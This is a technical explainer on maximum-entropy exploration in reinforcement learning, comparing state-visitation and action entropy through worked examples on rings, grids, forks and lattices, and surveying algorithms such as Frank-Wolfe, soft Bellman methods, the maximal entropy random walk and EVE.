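The same split works for long-run averages if T is equally likely to be any step of a very long run. On the ring of 100 states, an agent that always moves clockwise gets all of its 6.64 bits from I(S;T). The uniform policy has the same total, but 5.64 bits come from H(S|T), because the agent could be in any of 50 states at a late step. The remaining bit comes from I(S;T), because those 50 states depend on whether the step number is odd or even.

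Grytskyy and colleagues give the example of a ring, where always moving right is one of several optimal policies if action entropy has no weight. Giving action entropy any positive weight, however small, makes the uniform policy the only optimal one.

Discounting limits the state-visitation entropy of a fully predictable agent, because I(S;T) cannot exceed H(T), the entropy of the stopping time. Choosing T is equivalent to tossing a biased coin after each step until it lands on "stop". At γ = 0.9, each toss has an entropy of 0.469 bits and the average number of tosses is ten, so H(T) is 4.69 bits. At γ = 0.99, H(T) is 0.0808 × 100, or 8.08 bits.

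An agent reaches this ceiling only if it enters a new state at every step forever. The ceilings correspond to an even spread over about 26 states at γ = 0.9 and 270 at γ = 0.99, so a predictable agent in a larger environment will score well below log |S| even if its route is good. The clockwise agent on the ring of 100 states follows the same route at both values of γ, but its entropy is 4.69 bits at γ = 0.9 and 6.58 bits at γ = 0.99.

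A random agent can exceed the ceiling without visiting more states in a single run. If it starts in a lobby with 1,000 exits, picks one at random and stays where it ends up, H(d) is 9.44 bits at γ = 0.9, even though each run visits only two states.

### A single loop through every state

In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, an agent with a stationary deterministic policy eventually returns to a state it has already visited and then repeats the same loop forever. In the long run, it divides its time equally among the states on the loop and spends none elsewhere. From a fixed start, it therefore visits all states equally only if the loop is a Hamiltonian cycle, which passes through every state exactly once.

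The ring and the 20-state chain both have a Hamiltonian cycle, but the 3 × 3 grid does not. If each move takes the agent to a neighbouring square, it alternates between the four edge squares and the other five, so a loop without repeats contains at most eight squares. The best deterministic stationary policy circles the outside and never enters the centre. Its state-visitation entropy is 3 bits, below the uniform policy's 3.13 and the maximum of 3.16. A 4 × 4 grid has a loop through all 16 squares, so a deterministic policy can reach 4 bits there, compared with 3.96 for the uniform policy.

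The condition does not apply if the environment itself is random, as with the button that sends the agent to a random room.

Checking whether a particular loop visits every state once is easy, but finding such a loop can be very hard. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1976 proof that the problem is NP-complete. A method that always solved it in polynomial time would also yield polynomial-time methods for a huge class of other problems, and no such method is known. This applies to the worst case, and many environments are easy, including any rectangular grid with at least two rows and two columns and an even number of squares.

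NP-completeness also doesn't establish exactly how slow the best method must be. For that, researchers often relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is still NP-complete, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to think it takes exponential time.

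Eshragh and colleagues turn the cycle problem into a Markov decision process by making each node of the graph a state and each arrow an action that follows it. With discount factor β, an agent touring n states is at its starting state at steps 0, n, 2n and so on, so its discounted visits there add up to 1/(1 − β^n). A policy with a single random choice can have the same total, so a search for policies with this total can return one that isn't a tour.

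In the five-node example, the agent at node 1 takes a three-step loop through nodes 4 and 5 with probability β². Otherwise it goes to node 2 and moves back and forth between nodes 2 and 3 forever. Its expected discount on returning to node 1 is β² × β³ = β⁵, the same as for a five-step tour. At β = 0.9, the agent takes the loop with probability 0.81 each time it is at node 1, so every run eventually ends up alternating between nodes 2 and 3.

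The uniform policy and the clockwise agent differ in how much their return times vary. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this variation in a hardness proof. If the transition matrix is doubly stochastic and every state can be reached from every other, the average time to return to any state equals the number of states. On the ring of 100 states, this average is 100 steps for both policies. But only a Hamiltonian cycle makes the return time equal the number of states every time. When the environment is known, finding the best random policy for long-run coverage is tractable, but requiring a stationary policy to achieve perfectly even coverage without randomness makes the problem as hard as finding a Hamiltonian cycle.

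### When a fixed choice leaves a state out

*SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025), a paper on learning a state-entropy policy from recorded data, gives a minimal example in which a stationary policy has to be random. The example has three states and two actions. In the middle state, each action leads towards a different outer state, so an agent that always chooses the same action there misses one of them.

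Suppose each outer state leads straight back to the middle one. Under a deterministic stationary policy, the agent spends half its time in the middle state and half in one outer state, so the long-run state-visitation entropy is 1 bit. If the agent instead chooses between the outer states with a fair coin toss, it spends half its time in the middle and a quarter in each outer state, which gives 1.5 bits. No policy can do better, because the agent has to pass through the middle on every other step.

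The loss grows with the number of exits. Consider a hub with n exits, each leading to a room whose only door leads back to the hub. A deterministic stationary policy still gives 1 bit of state entropy, but choosing exits uniformly at random gives 1 + ½ log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for four exits and 6 bits for 1,024. The loss has no upper limit, which supports Lee and colleagues' remark that a deterministic policy can be arbitrarily bad for state entropy.

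Grytskyy and colleagues show that as the weight on action entropy falls to zero, the policy that is best for state entropy becomes deterministic except where several actions have equal value. That exception applies at the hub, where the exits are equally valuable by symmetry. Coverage is even only if the agent divides its choices among the exits in the right proportions.

### Why a stationary policy is enough on average

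Hazan and colleagues cite a standard lemma that for any policy, even one that uses its whole history, some stationary policy, which may choose actions at random, has exactly the same discounted visitation distribution. The search for the highest H(d) can therefore be limited to stationary policies.

The construction takes one line. Let d(s,a) be the discounted share of time in which the original policy is in state s and takes action a. The new policy chooses actions in the same proportions:

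π'(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s)

In states that the original policy never visits, π' can do anything. To see why the construction works, note that every policy satisfies the balance equation

d(s') = (1 − γ) d₀(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) P(s'|s,a)

where d₀ is the distribution over starting states. The agent is in s' either because it started there or because it arrived from another state, and the probability of arriving depends only on the previous state and action. Replacing d(s,a) with d(s)π'(a|s) turns this into the balance equation for π'. For γ < 1 that equation has only one solution, so π' must have the same d as the original policy.

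For example, an agent that starts at the hub with four exits and takes the exits in turn leaves the hub at steps 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At γ = 0.9, the first exit gets the most weight because the agent takes it earliest, and the matching stationary policy chooses the four exits with probabilities of 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%. As γ approaches 1, each probability approaches 25%.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) states a similar result for runs of a fixed length, where the policy may depend on the step number as well as the state. In both results, the policies match only on average over runs. Within a single run, the agent that takes exits in order visits every room once before repeating any, while the random agent may choose the same room several times in a row.

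### Memory in place of chance

The lemma replaces memory with random choice, but the reverse is often possible too. In the hub with four exits, an agent that takes the exits in turn spends the same long-run share of its time in each state as one that chooses uniformly, so both have 2 bits of state-visitation entropy. Starting from the hub, it sees every room within 7 steps, while the random agent takes 15.7 on average. It only has to remember which exit comes next.

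*Rotor walks* apply this rule to every state. Each state keeps a pointer to one of its exits, and whenever the agent leaves, the pointer moves to the next exit in a fixed order. Holroyd and Propp (2009), in *Rotor Walks and Markov Chains*, prove that if there are finitely many states and every state can be reached from every other, the agent's share of time in each state converges to that of the corresponding random walk. After t steps the error is at most a constant divided by t, whereas for random walks it typically shrinks only like 1/√t. *Orbits of rotor-router operation and stationary distribution of random walks* (2014) also notes that the long-run shares match on graphs with one-way connections.

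The agent need not use a square's exits equally often. On the 3 × 3 grid, the best random policy moves from an edge square to the centre one time in five. A pointer with five positions, one for the centre and two for each neighbouring corner, produces the same proportions. If the agent also takes the exits from the corners and the centre in turn, it reaches the full 3.16 bits in the long run without any randomness. This works when actions have predictable results, because a pointer can replace the agent's random choices but not randomness in the environment.

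Taking actions in turn has the same faults as a random policy, as well as the same merits. On the 20-state chain, suppose the agent alternates between "return" and "advance" in each state, beginning with "return". Before reaching state 20, it must visit state 19 twice, state 18 four times, state 17 eight times and so on. This takes 1,048,574 steps, exactly the uniform policy's average. If every state begins with "advance" instead, the agent reaches state 20 in 19 steps, but its long-run shares of visits to each state are just as uneven.

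The action entropy of an agent with a pointer depends on what counts as the state, as it does for the walker that keeps its direction. The agent's choice at the hub has 2 bits of entropy if the state is only the room, and none if the state includes the pointer.

### Coverage in one run and across many

H(d) measures the spread of the agent's visits after averaging them over runs. We can also measure the spread within each run and then average the results. This average single-run entropy is never larger than H(d), and the difference is the mutual information between the state and the run, which is how much knowing the run reduces uncertainty about the state.

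In the earlier example, an agent starts at a fork, chooses one of two branches at random and stays there. Its many-run entropy is 1.37 bits at γ = 0.9. Each run has a share of 0.1 at the fork and 0.9 on one branch, so the single-run entropy is 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.9 bits measures how much the runs differ from one another. For a predictable agent with a fixed start in a deterministic environment, all runs are identical, so the two entropies are equal.

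Mutti and colleagues propose maximizing the average single-run entropy over runs of a fixed length. They argue that researchers who estimate state entropy from a finite batch of experience are already closer to this objective than to H(d). They prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for it. In the proof, they treat the whole history so far as the state and give a single reward at the end of the run, equal to the entropy of the visits. This makes it an ordinary reward problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

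A policy without memory can fail to visit every state in a run. Suppose the two branches now lead back to the fork, and each run starts the agent on one of them at random. The agent then goes to the fork and chooses a branch, where the run ends. With memory, it can choose the other branch and visit all three states once, for an entropy of 1.585 bits in every run. Without memory, it returns to the first branch in half the runs, and the entropy in those runs is 0.918 bits.

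| Rule at the fork | Many-run entropy (bits) | Average single-run entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the branch not yet visited | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.585 | 1.25 |
| Always go left | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The agent with memory and the coin-tosser have the same many-run entropy but different single-run entropies. On average, the coin-tosser's single-run entropy is the same as if it went left every time, so its randomness doesn't help.

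Mutti and colleagues call the shortfall regret and derive bounds on it. If a memoryless policy gives probability π to the right action, the regret at that decision is at least (1 − π) times the gap between the best and second-best possible entropies, and at most (1 − π) times the gap between the best and the worst. The policy that tosses a coin at the fork has only two possible outcomes, so the second-best entropy is also the worst, and both bounds equal ½ × (1.585 − 0.918), or 0.33 bits.

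An agent that chooses actions using only the step number can sometimes do as well as one that uses its whole history. Mutti and colleagues illustrate their argument with an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to tour both. If it picks a room by coin toss each time it is in the middle, it tours the same room twice in half of all runs. It could avoid this by using the step number to go left at the start and right when it returns. The step number is not enough in the fork example, because the correct choice depends on where the agent randomly ended up.

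A policy with a clock doesn't need randomness. It uses its rule for a given state and step at most once per run, so randomizing that rule only averages the results of the deterministic choices, and at least one of those choices does as well as the average. A stationary policy can benefit from randomness because it uses the same rule every time it visits a state. In the hub with four exits, over runs with four visits to rooms, the single-run entropy is 1 bit if the policy always takes the same exit, 1.66 bits on average if it chooses uniformly at random, and 2 bits if it takes the exits in turn.

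This qualifies one of the paper's results. Mutti and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy has positive regret whenever every optimal memoryless policy randomizes in the current state. They count policies with a clock as memoryless, but at least one optimal policy with a clock is always deterministic, so the condition never holds for these policies. They can still have positive regret, as in the fork example.

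Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, using a chain of reductions from 3-SAT. A more direct argument uses Hamiltonian routes, which visit every state exactly once. If the number of visits in a run equals the number of states |S|, the run's entropy reaches log |S| only if the agent follows such a route. A method that always found the best single-run policy would therefore also show whether a Hamiltonian route exists.

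Treating each history as a separate state is possible only for small problems, since |S| states and n steps allow up to |S|^n histories, or 59,049 for three states and ten steps. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of visits, so it is enough to record the current state and the number of visits to each state. There are only 66 ways to divide ten visits among three states. This shortcut becomes less useful as the number of states grows. For larger problems, Mutti and colleagues suggest approximations such as remembering only the last few states or keeping a visit record that gives less weight to older visits.

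Experiments tested the theory in two three-state environments over 100 runs. In a simplified version of the two rooms, the best policy with memory followed an optimal route in every run, while the best stationary policy chose at random in the middle and often did worse. Remembering two states would be enough to follow an optimal route there. In River Swim, where one state is hard to reach, both policies reached it equally well, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other states. These environments are too small to show how much a policy would gain from memory in practice.

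The difference between the two entropies shrinks when the agent pools experience from several runs. In the fork example where the agent stays on the branch it chooses, one run always misses a branch, but ten runs all miss the same branch only 0.2% of the time. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general bound, proportional to 1/√n, on the loss from optimizing the many-run objective when only n runs are available. The proof assumes that the objective changes at a limited rate as the visit shares change, which is not strictly true of entropy when a share is close to zero.

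In the paper's experiment, the policy that maximized many-run entropy did clearly worse at covering the states within a single run, even in a three-state environment with runs of six steps. Over 1,000 runs, a deterministic policy with memory divided its time equally among the states every time, while the policy that maximized many-run entropy randomized in all three states and sometimes covered them unevenly. The paper gives the practical example of a robot that trains in a simulator and then gets one attempt in the real world. A high H(d) would not help this robot much if half of its possible runs missed the same part of the building.

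## Computing the best policy under each objective

On a ring or a 3 × 3 grid, symmetry and a short calculation are enough to find the best policy. Larger environments require an algorithm, which differs between the two objectives. Action entropy is a sum over time steps, so standard methods can maximize it with slight modifications. State-visitation entropy depends on how the agent divides its time among all the states, so maximizing it takes extra work to convert it into problems that standard methods can solve.

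The fork from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* is small enough that we can run both kinds of algorithm on it by hand. The agent starts at the fork, moves to the left or right branch, and stays there. Suppose the only action in the left branch is to wait, and the right branch has four buttons that do nothing. There is no reward, and γ = 0.9.

### Action entropy as a reward for each step

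Let V(s) be the soft value of state s, the largest discounted sum of reward plus α times action entropy that the agent can expect from s onwards. Let Q(s,a) be the same sum when the agent's first action is a, leaving out the entropy of that first choice. They satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = max_π Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)] = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

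The policy that reaches the maximum is a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α)

For any distribution over actions in state s, the sum in the second line equals α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α) minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to the softmax. The divergence is zero when the distribution is the softmax and positive otherwise, so the softmax maximizes the sum.

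In the fork example, the agent collects 2 bits per step forever on the right branch, which is worth 20 bits at γ = 0.9. Discounted one step back to the fork, going right is worth 18 bits and going left is worth 0. With α = 1 and entropy in bits, the softmax probabilities are proportional to 2^Q, so the agent goes left with probability 1/262,145. It gives up nearly all the entropy of its first choice, which could be at most 1 bit, to get 2 bits at every later step.

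This policy has an average action entropy of 1.8 bits and a state-visitation entropy of 0.47 bits, out of a possible 1.37. The uniform policy has an average action entropy of only 1 bit because half of its runs take the left branch. When states offer different numbers of actions, an agent that maximizes action entropy can therefore behave almost predictably at some of them.

The agent can find the soft values by setting them all to 0 and applying the equations repeatedly. The right branch's value is 2 bits after one sweep, 3.8 after two and 5.42 after three. After 50 sweeps it is within about 0.1 bits of 20. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the method converges from any starting values.

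Haarnoja and colleagues derive soft actor-critic from an exact procedure that alternates between two steps. The first computes the soft Q-values of the current policy, and the second moves the policy towards the softmax of those values. They prove that no round makes the policy worse, and that with finitely many actions the procedure converges to the best policy in the class the agent can represent. Large or continuous environments rule out a table of values, so soft actor-critic approximates both steps with neural networks, and the proof does not cover this approximation.

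*Mind Your Entropy* (2025) gives future action entropy a value function separate from the one for reward. For a fixed policy, each sweep of updates to this function shrinks errors by a factor of γ, as it would for an ordinary reward.

The bonus −log π(a|s) depends on the policy only through its action probabilities in state s, so the agent can solve for one state at a time, taking the values of the next states as given.

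### Why state-visitation entropy is harder

State-visitation entropy, H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s), can also be written as an average reward, where the reward for being in state s is −log d(s). This reward changes with the policy, because d(s) depends on the agent's choices in every state that leads to s.

Suppose the agent at the fork always goes left. The right branch then has the higher reward because it is unvisited, so an agent optimizing this reward switches to always going right. The left branch then has the higher reward, and the agent switches back. It alternates forever between two policies that each have 0.47 bits of state entropy. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni observed that methods that recompute the reward after each policy change can oscillate, and they had to mix the old and new rewards to stabilize them.

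A fixed reward doesn't solve the problem either. Whatever rewards the two branches have, always going left or always going right is optimal. If the rewards are equal, every split is optimal, not just the even one.

Another method is to improve H(d) by making small adjustments to the policy. Hazan and colleagues use a six-state environment to prove that H(d) is not concave in the policy, so concavity can't guarantee that this method avoids getting stuck at a local maximum below the global one. A function is concave if its value at the average of any two inputs is at least the average of its values at those inputs.

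This numerical example uses six states arranged in a triangle. The agent starts at the top and moves down-left or down-right to one of two middle states. It then moves down-left or down-right again to one of three bottom states, where it stays. Both middle states can lead to the bottom centre state. If γ is close to 1, the agent spends nearly all of its time in the bottom row.

| Policy | Top: goes left | Middle left: goes left | Middle right: goes right | Time in the bottom states |
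|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of their probabilities | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |
| Average of their visits | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The first two policies both reach the maximum of 1.585 bits, but averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that reaches only 1.56 bits. This is because the chance of reaching a bottom corner is the product of two probabilities, and averaging each probability before multiplying generally gives a different result from averaging the products. The policy in the last row keeps the 1.585 bits. It is recovered from the average of how often the first two policies visit each state-action pair, which weights each policy's rule in a state by how often that policy is there.

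The remedy is to make the visits d(s,a) the unknowns instead of the policy:

maximize −Σ_s d(s) log d(s), where d(s) = Σ_a d(s,a)

subject to d(s,a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') d(s',a')

The last line uses the balance equation, which every policy's visits satisfy, as a set of flow constraints. These constraints are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Entropy is also concave in d, so any local maximum is a global maximum. If the transition probabilities are known, a standard solver can find the best d, and π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s) gives a policy that achieves it.

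Action entropy is also concave in these unknowns. Neu and colleagues prove this for long-run averages, and *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* uses the same form for the discounted problem. Maximizing either objective is therefore a convex program, but only the action-entropy problem can also be solved one state at a time.

### The Frank-Wolfe method

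The convex program has an unknown for every pair of state and action and requires the transition probabilities. Hazan and colleagues avoid writing it out. They use the Frank-Wolfe method, a general technique that maximizes a concave function by solving a series of linear problems. Here each linear problem is an ordinary reinforcement-learning task with a fixed reward:

1. Start with any policy, as the only member of a mixture.
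2. Estimate the visitation distribution d of the mixture.
3. Give each state the reward −log d(s). (The exact derivative of the entropy is −log d(s) − 1, but the constant makes no difference.)
4. Use any standard method to find a good policy for this reward.
5. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight η, multiply the other weights by 1 − η, and return to step 2.

At the start of each run, the agent uses the weights to pick one policy at random from the finished mixture and follows it throughout.

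Suppose the first policy always goes left at the fork and η = 0.1. The next seven rounds all add "always go right", which lowers the weight of "always go left" to 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. The left branch is now the less visited one, so the eighth round adds "always go left" again. From then on, the weight of "always go left" alternates between roughly 0.47 and 0.53, and the state entropy stays within 0.003 bits of the maximum. The equivalent stationary policy goes left about half the time. Without the mixture, the agent would switch forever between always going left and always going right.

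The iteration bound comes from one inequality. Let the gap be the difference between the maximum and the mixture's current score, and let c measure how quickly the reward changes as the visits change. If steps 2 and 4 are exact, each round gives

new gap ≤ (1 − η) × old gap + c η²

The first term is the progress. If the linear approximation were exact, moving a fraction η of the way towards the new policy would close at least a fraction η of the gap. The second term is the error of that approximation. After many rounds the gap is at most about cη, so reducing it to ε requires η to be around ε/c. Allowing for inexact steps, Hazan and colleagues prove that (10c/ε) log(10B/ε) rounds are enough, where B is the largest size of the reward.

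The number of states doesn't appear in this bound, and the paper's introduction emphasizes that. It reappears for entropy itself, because −log d(s) grows without limit as d(s) approaches 0, so there is no finite c or B. Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant, ε/(20|S|), to d(s) inside the logarithm. The bound becomes

(400|S|/ε²) × log(10 log|S| / ε)

with natural logarithms throughout. For the three-state fork and an error of 0.1 (0.14 bits), this is about 564,000 rounds, each of which involves solving a reinforcement-learning task. Seven were enough above. The bound establishes that the work grows polynomially, but it is useless as an estimate of how long the method takes.

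### How many runs the agent needs

In an unknown environment, the agent also has to estimate d from experience, and the Frank-Wolfe method needs an accurate new estimate in every round. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin and colleagues reduce the amount of experience needed by treating the problem as a game. A forecaster predicts which state-action pairs the agent will visit, and a sampler gets a higher reward for visiting pairs to which the forecaster gave a low probability.

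The forecaster adds one to each state-action pair's visit count, then divides by the sum of these adjusted counts to get its prediction for the pair. The sampler's reward for a pair is the negative logarithm of this prediction, plus a bonus if the pair's transitions are still uncertain. Adding one keeps the reward finite, so the entropy needs no smoothing. A single run per round is enough because the counts average over all previous rounds.

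They also study path entropy, which can be maximized by solving the soft Bellman equation with the entropy of the next state as the reward for each action. The agent collects data, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the equation. The table lists upper bounds on the number of n-step runs needed to come within ε of the maximum, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Entropy | Runs needed |
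|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe | Visitation | n⁴∣S∣²∣A∣/ε³ + ∣S∣³/ε⁶ |
| Prediction game | Visitation | n⁴∣S∣²∣A∣/ε² + n∣S∣∣A∣/ε |
| Prediction game with an action-entropy bonus | Visitation | n²∣S∣∣A∣/ε² + n⁸∣S∣⁴∣A∣/ε |
| Soft Bellman equation with optimistic values | Path | n³∣S∣∣A∣/ε² + n³∣S∣²∣A∣/ε |
| Soft Bellman equation after a separate exploration phase | Path | n⁸∣S∣⁴∣A∣/ε |

Once ε is small enough, halving it multiplies the Frank-Wolfe bound by 64, the prediction game's by 4 and the last one by 2. The last bound grows most slowly because the softmax changes smoothly, so an error of δ in the Q-values lowers the policy's score by only about δ². The agent can therefore tolerate Q-value errors of about √ε, and estimating the Q-values that accurately takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε.

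The advantage is mostly theoretical. The last bound has much larger powers of n and |S|, so it falls below the leading term of the row above only when ε is less than 1/(n⁵|S|³). For 31 states and runs of 20 steps, that threshold is about 1 in 95 billion. These are also upper bounds, so they don't prove that state-visitation entropy is inherently harder to maximize. Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture that the best possible bound for it is also proportional to 1/ε.

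Their visitation entropy also differs slightly from H(d), because it sums the entropy of the state-action pair at each step of a run. An agent that always moves clockwise around a ring therefore scores zero, although it visits every state. They recommend the measure for environments whose transitions change from step to step, and conjecture that a small change to the prediction game would give a similar complexity for the version Hazan and colleagues use.

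They did use that other version in an experiment on a double chain of 31 states with two actions, where the agent moves the wrong way 10% of the time. Over 100,000 steps, the best policy for visitation entropy had the most even state counts, while the best policy for path entropy was almost the same as acting at random. This agrees with their proof that the uniform policy maximizes path entropy when transitions are deterministic and every state has the same number of actions.

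### The maximal entropy random walk

When states have different numbers of actions, the policy with the most long-run action entropy has an explicit formula, provided that moves are deterministic and no two actions lead to the same place. The environment is then a graph, and the agent chooses a neighbour at each step. Without a discount, a reward or a temperature, the soft Bellman equation becomes

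V(i) + ρ = log Σ_j exp V(j)

where j runs over the neighbours of i and ρ is the action entropy per step. Writing ψ_i for exp V(i) and λ for exp ρ turns this into

λ ψ_i = Σ_j ψ_j

This is the eigenvector equation of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. The solution with all ψ_i positive has the largest eigenvalue λ. The softmax policy moves from i to a neighbour j with probability

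ψ_j / (λ ψ_i)

If every connection works both ways, the agent spends a fraction ψ_i² of its time in state i, with ψ scaled so that these fractions sum to 1. This is the maximal entropy random walk. Burda and colleagues trace the construction to Shannon and credit Parry with formalizing it.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Each intermediate ψ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel, leaving ψ_end/(λ^t ψ_start) for a path of t steps. This probability is the same for every path with the same length and endpoints. The number of possible paths grows like λ^t, so no policy can have more than log λ of entropy per step, and this policy reaches that limit.

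A line of 20 states shows how uneven the visits can be. The agent moves to a neighbour at each step, so the two end states have one action and the others have two. Here ψ_i is proportional to sin(πi/21).

| Policy | Time in each end state | Time in each middle state | Action entropy (bits) | State entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.6% | 5.3% | 0.947 | 4.30 |
| Maximal entropy random walk | 0.2% | 9.5% | 0.984 | 3.95 |

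The agent has no choice of action at either end and loses up to 1 bit of action entropy there, so it stays near the middle. This gains 0.04 bits of action entropy and loses 0.35 bits of state entropy. If every state has the same number of neighbours, ψ is constant and the walk is the uniform policy.

The effect is much stronger in large environments with small irregularities. In *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (2008), Burda, Duda and colleagues removed a few links at random from a square lattice whose edges wrap around. The uniform policy still visits a state with a missing link three quarters as often as an intact one. The maximal entropy random walk spends nearly all its time in one roughly circular region, the largest one with no missing links. The agent has fewer choices near a missing link, and over an endless run even a small loss of entropy per step outweighs the entropy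 available from travelling elsewhere.

They estimate that this region covers ln L / |ln(1 − q)| states on an L × L lattice with a fraction q of its links missing. With a tenth of the links missing, that is about 35 of the 1,600 states on a 40 × 40 lattice, and about 66 of the million states on a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice. The formula is an approximation for large lattices, but their calculations on 40 × 40 lattices with up to a tenth of the links missing also show the concentration.

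Before it settles, the agent moves from one intact region to a larger one, staying in each for a while. In the long run, an agent that maximizes action entropy on such a lattice leaves almost all of it nearly unvisited, even though it can reach every state. Someone who watched only a short run could easily mistake the early movement between regions for exploration.

### An eigenvector method for visits

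EVE (EigenVector-based Exploration), a method from Adamczyk and colleagues, uses eigenvectors to spread the agent's visits across states. Its main advantage is that it needs no rollouts, the trial runs that other methods use to measure d after each policy change.

When some moves are one-way, a single eigenvector no longer determines the visits. The long-run share of time is instead a product of two numbers, d(s,a) = u(s,a) v(s,a), where u looks ahead to what can follow the pair (s,a) and v looks back to what can lead to it. Both are eigenvectors of a matrix that combines the transition probabilities, a reference policy and the reward. EVE sets the reward to −log(u v), so that it automatically matches the visits it produces. This makes the equations circular, but v can be eliminated, which leaves an update for u alone. In its simplest form, with x standing for a pair of state and action,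 the update is

u(x) ← √[ Σ_y P(y|x) u(y) / Σ_w P(x|w)/u(w) ]

Here P is the probability of moving from one pair to the next under the reference policy, y runs over the pairs that can follow x, and w runs over the pairs that can precede x.

The result still includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy. EVE therefore multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by u, rescales them to sum to 1 in each state, and repeats the calculation with the resulting policy as the new reference. The penalty is zero when the new policy and the reference agree. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the inner update converges to a unique solution if the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other and its visits don't follow a fixed cycle.

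In a small grid with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start, EVE reached a higher entropy in fewer updates than the Frank-Wolfe method and several methods based on rollouts. The comparison used a known transition matrix. Without one, the agent would have to learn a model that predicts both what follows and what precedes each state-action pair. As published, EVE also requires deterministic transitions.

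EVE maximizes the joint entropy H(S,A), not H(S) alone, so it can improve on the uniform policy only where some moves can't be undone directly, as at the cliff. On a graph whose connections all work both ways, the uniform policy visits each state in proportion to its number of neighbours. It therefore uses every connection equally often in each direction, which already gives the largest possible joint entropy.

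This whole family of methods is hard to scale. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) criticizes some constrained exploration methods for depending on models or visit counts that don't scale beyond small discrete environments.

### Weighting the two entropies

Grytskyy and colleagues combine both objectives by maximizing long-run average reward plus

α H(A|S) + β H(S)

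They prove that this is concave in the visits for any weights that are not negative. When both weights are positive, they also remove the flow constraints by giving each state a number V(s) and minimizing

Z = Σ_s [ Σ_a exp(A(s,a)/α) ]^(α/β), where A(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s)

At the minimum, the flows balance automatically. The best policy is again a softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(A(s,a)/α), and the fraction of time spent in each state is that state's term in the sum divided by Z. When moves are deterministic and there is no reward, the paper solves this with a repeated update. For α = β, the update has the same form as EVE's but works on states instead of pairs. The paper reports that the update converges but does not prove it.

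Their worked example has two outer states and n inner states. From an outer state, the agent can go to the other outer state or to any inner state. From an inner state, it can only go to one of the two outer states. With n = 8, there are nine actions in each outer state and two in each inner state, so the agent can achieve higher action entropy in the outer states. But to spread its visits evenly across all states, it has to spend more time in the inner states, because there are four times as many of them.

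By symmetry, the visits depend on a single number, the probability q that an agent in an outer state goes to the other outer state. Let O be the total share of time in the two outer states. The agent arrives there from every inner state, and from an outer state with probability q, so

O = (1 − O) + qO, which gives O = 1/(2 − q)

If only action entropy counts, the best policy is the maximal entropy random walk. The eigenvector equations are λψ_outer = ψ_outer + 8ψ_inner and λψ_inner = 2ψ_outer. Together they give λ² − λ − 16 = 0, so λ is (1 + √65)/2, or 4.53. The policy has q = 1/λ, or 0.221, so the agent spends 0.281 of its time in each outer state. The action entropy is log₂ 4.53, or 2.18 bits.

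With equal weights on the two entropies, the agent maximizes the joint entropy of states and actions. All connections here run in both directions, so the uniform policy is optimal, with q = 1/9.

State entropy would be highest if the agent spent a tenth of its time in each state, which would make the outer states' total share O = 0.2. Flow balance requires O to be at least 1/2, and state entropy falls as O rises above 0.2, so the best policy for state entropy alone has O = 1/2, which requires q = 0. The agent then alternates between outer and inner states, spending 1/4 of its time in each outer state and 1/16 in each inner state.

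For this last case, the paper gives q = 1/(1 + ne^(−u)), where u is the difference in V between outer and inner states. For n = 8, this gives q = 0.059. The formula omits the division by α in the paper's general solution. Replacing u with u/α makes q go to 0 as α goes to 0, which agrees with the flow balance.

| What counts | q | Time in each outer state | Time in each inner state | State entropy (bits) | Action entropy (bits) |
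|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy only | 0.221 | 0.281 | 0.055 | 2.86 | 2.18 |
| Both equally | 0.111 | 0.265 | 0.059 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| State entropy only | 0 | 0.250 | 0.0625 | 3.00 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

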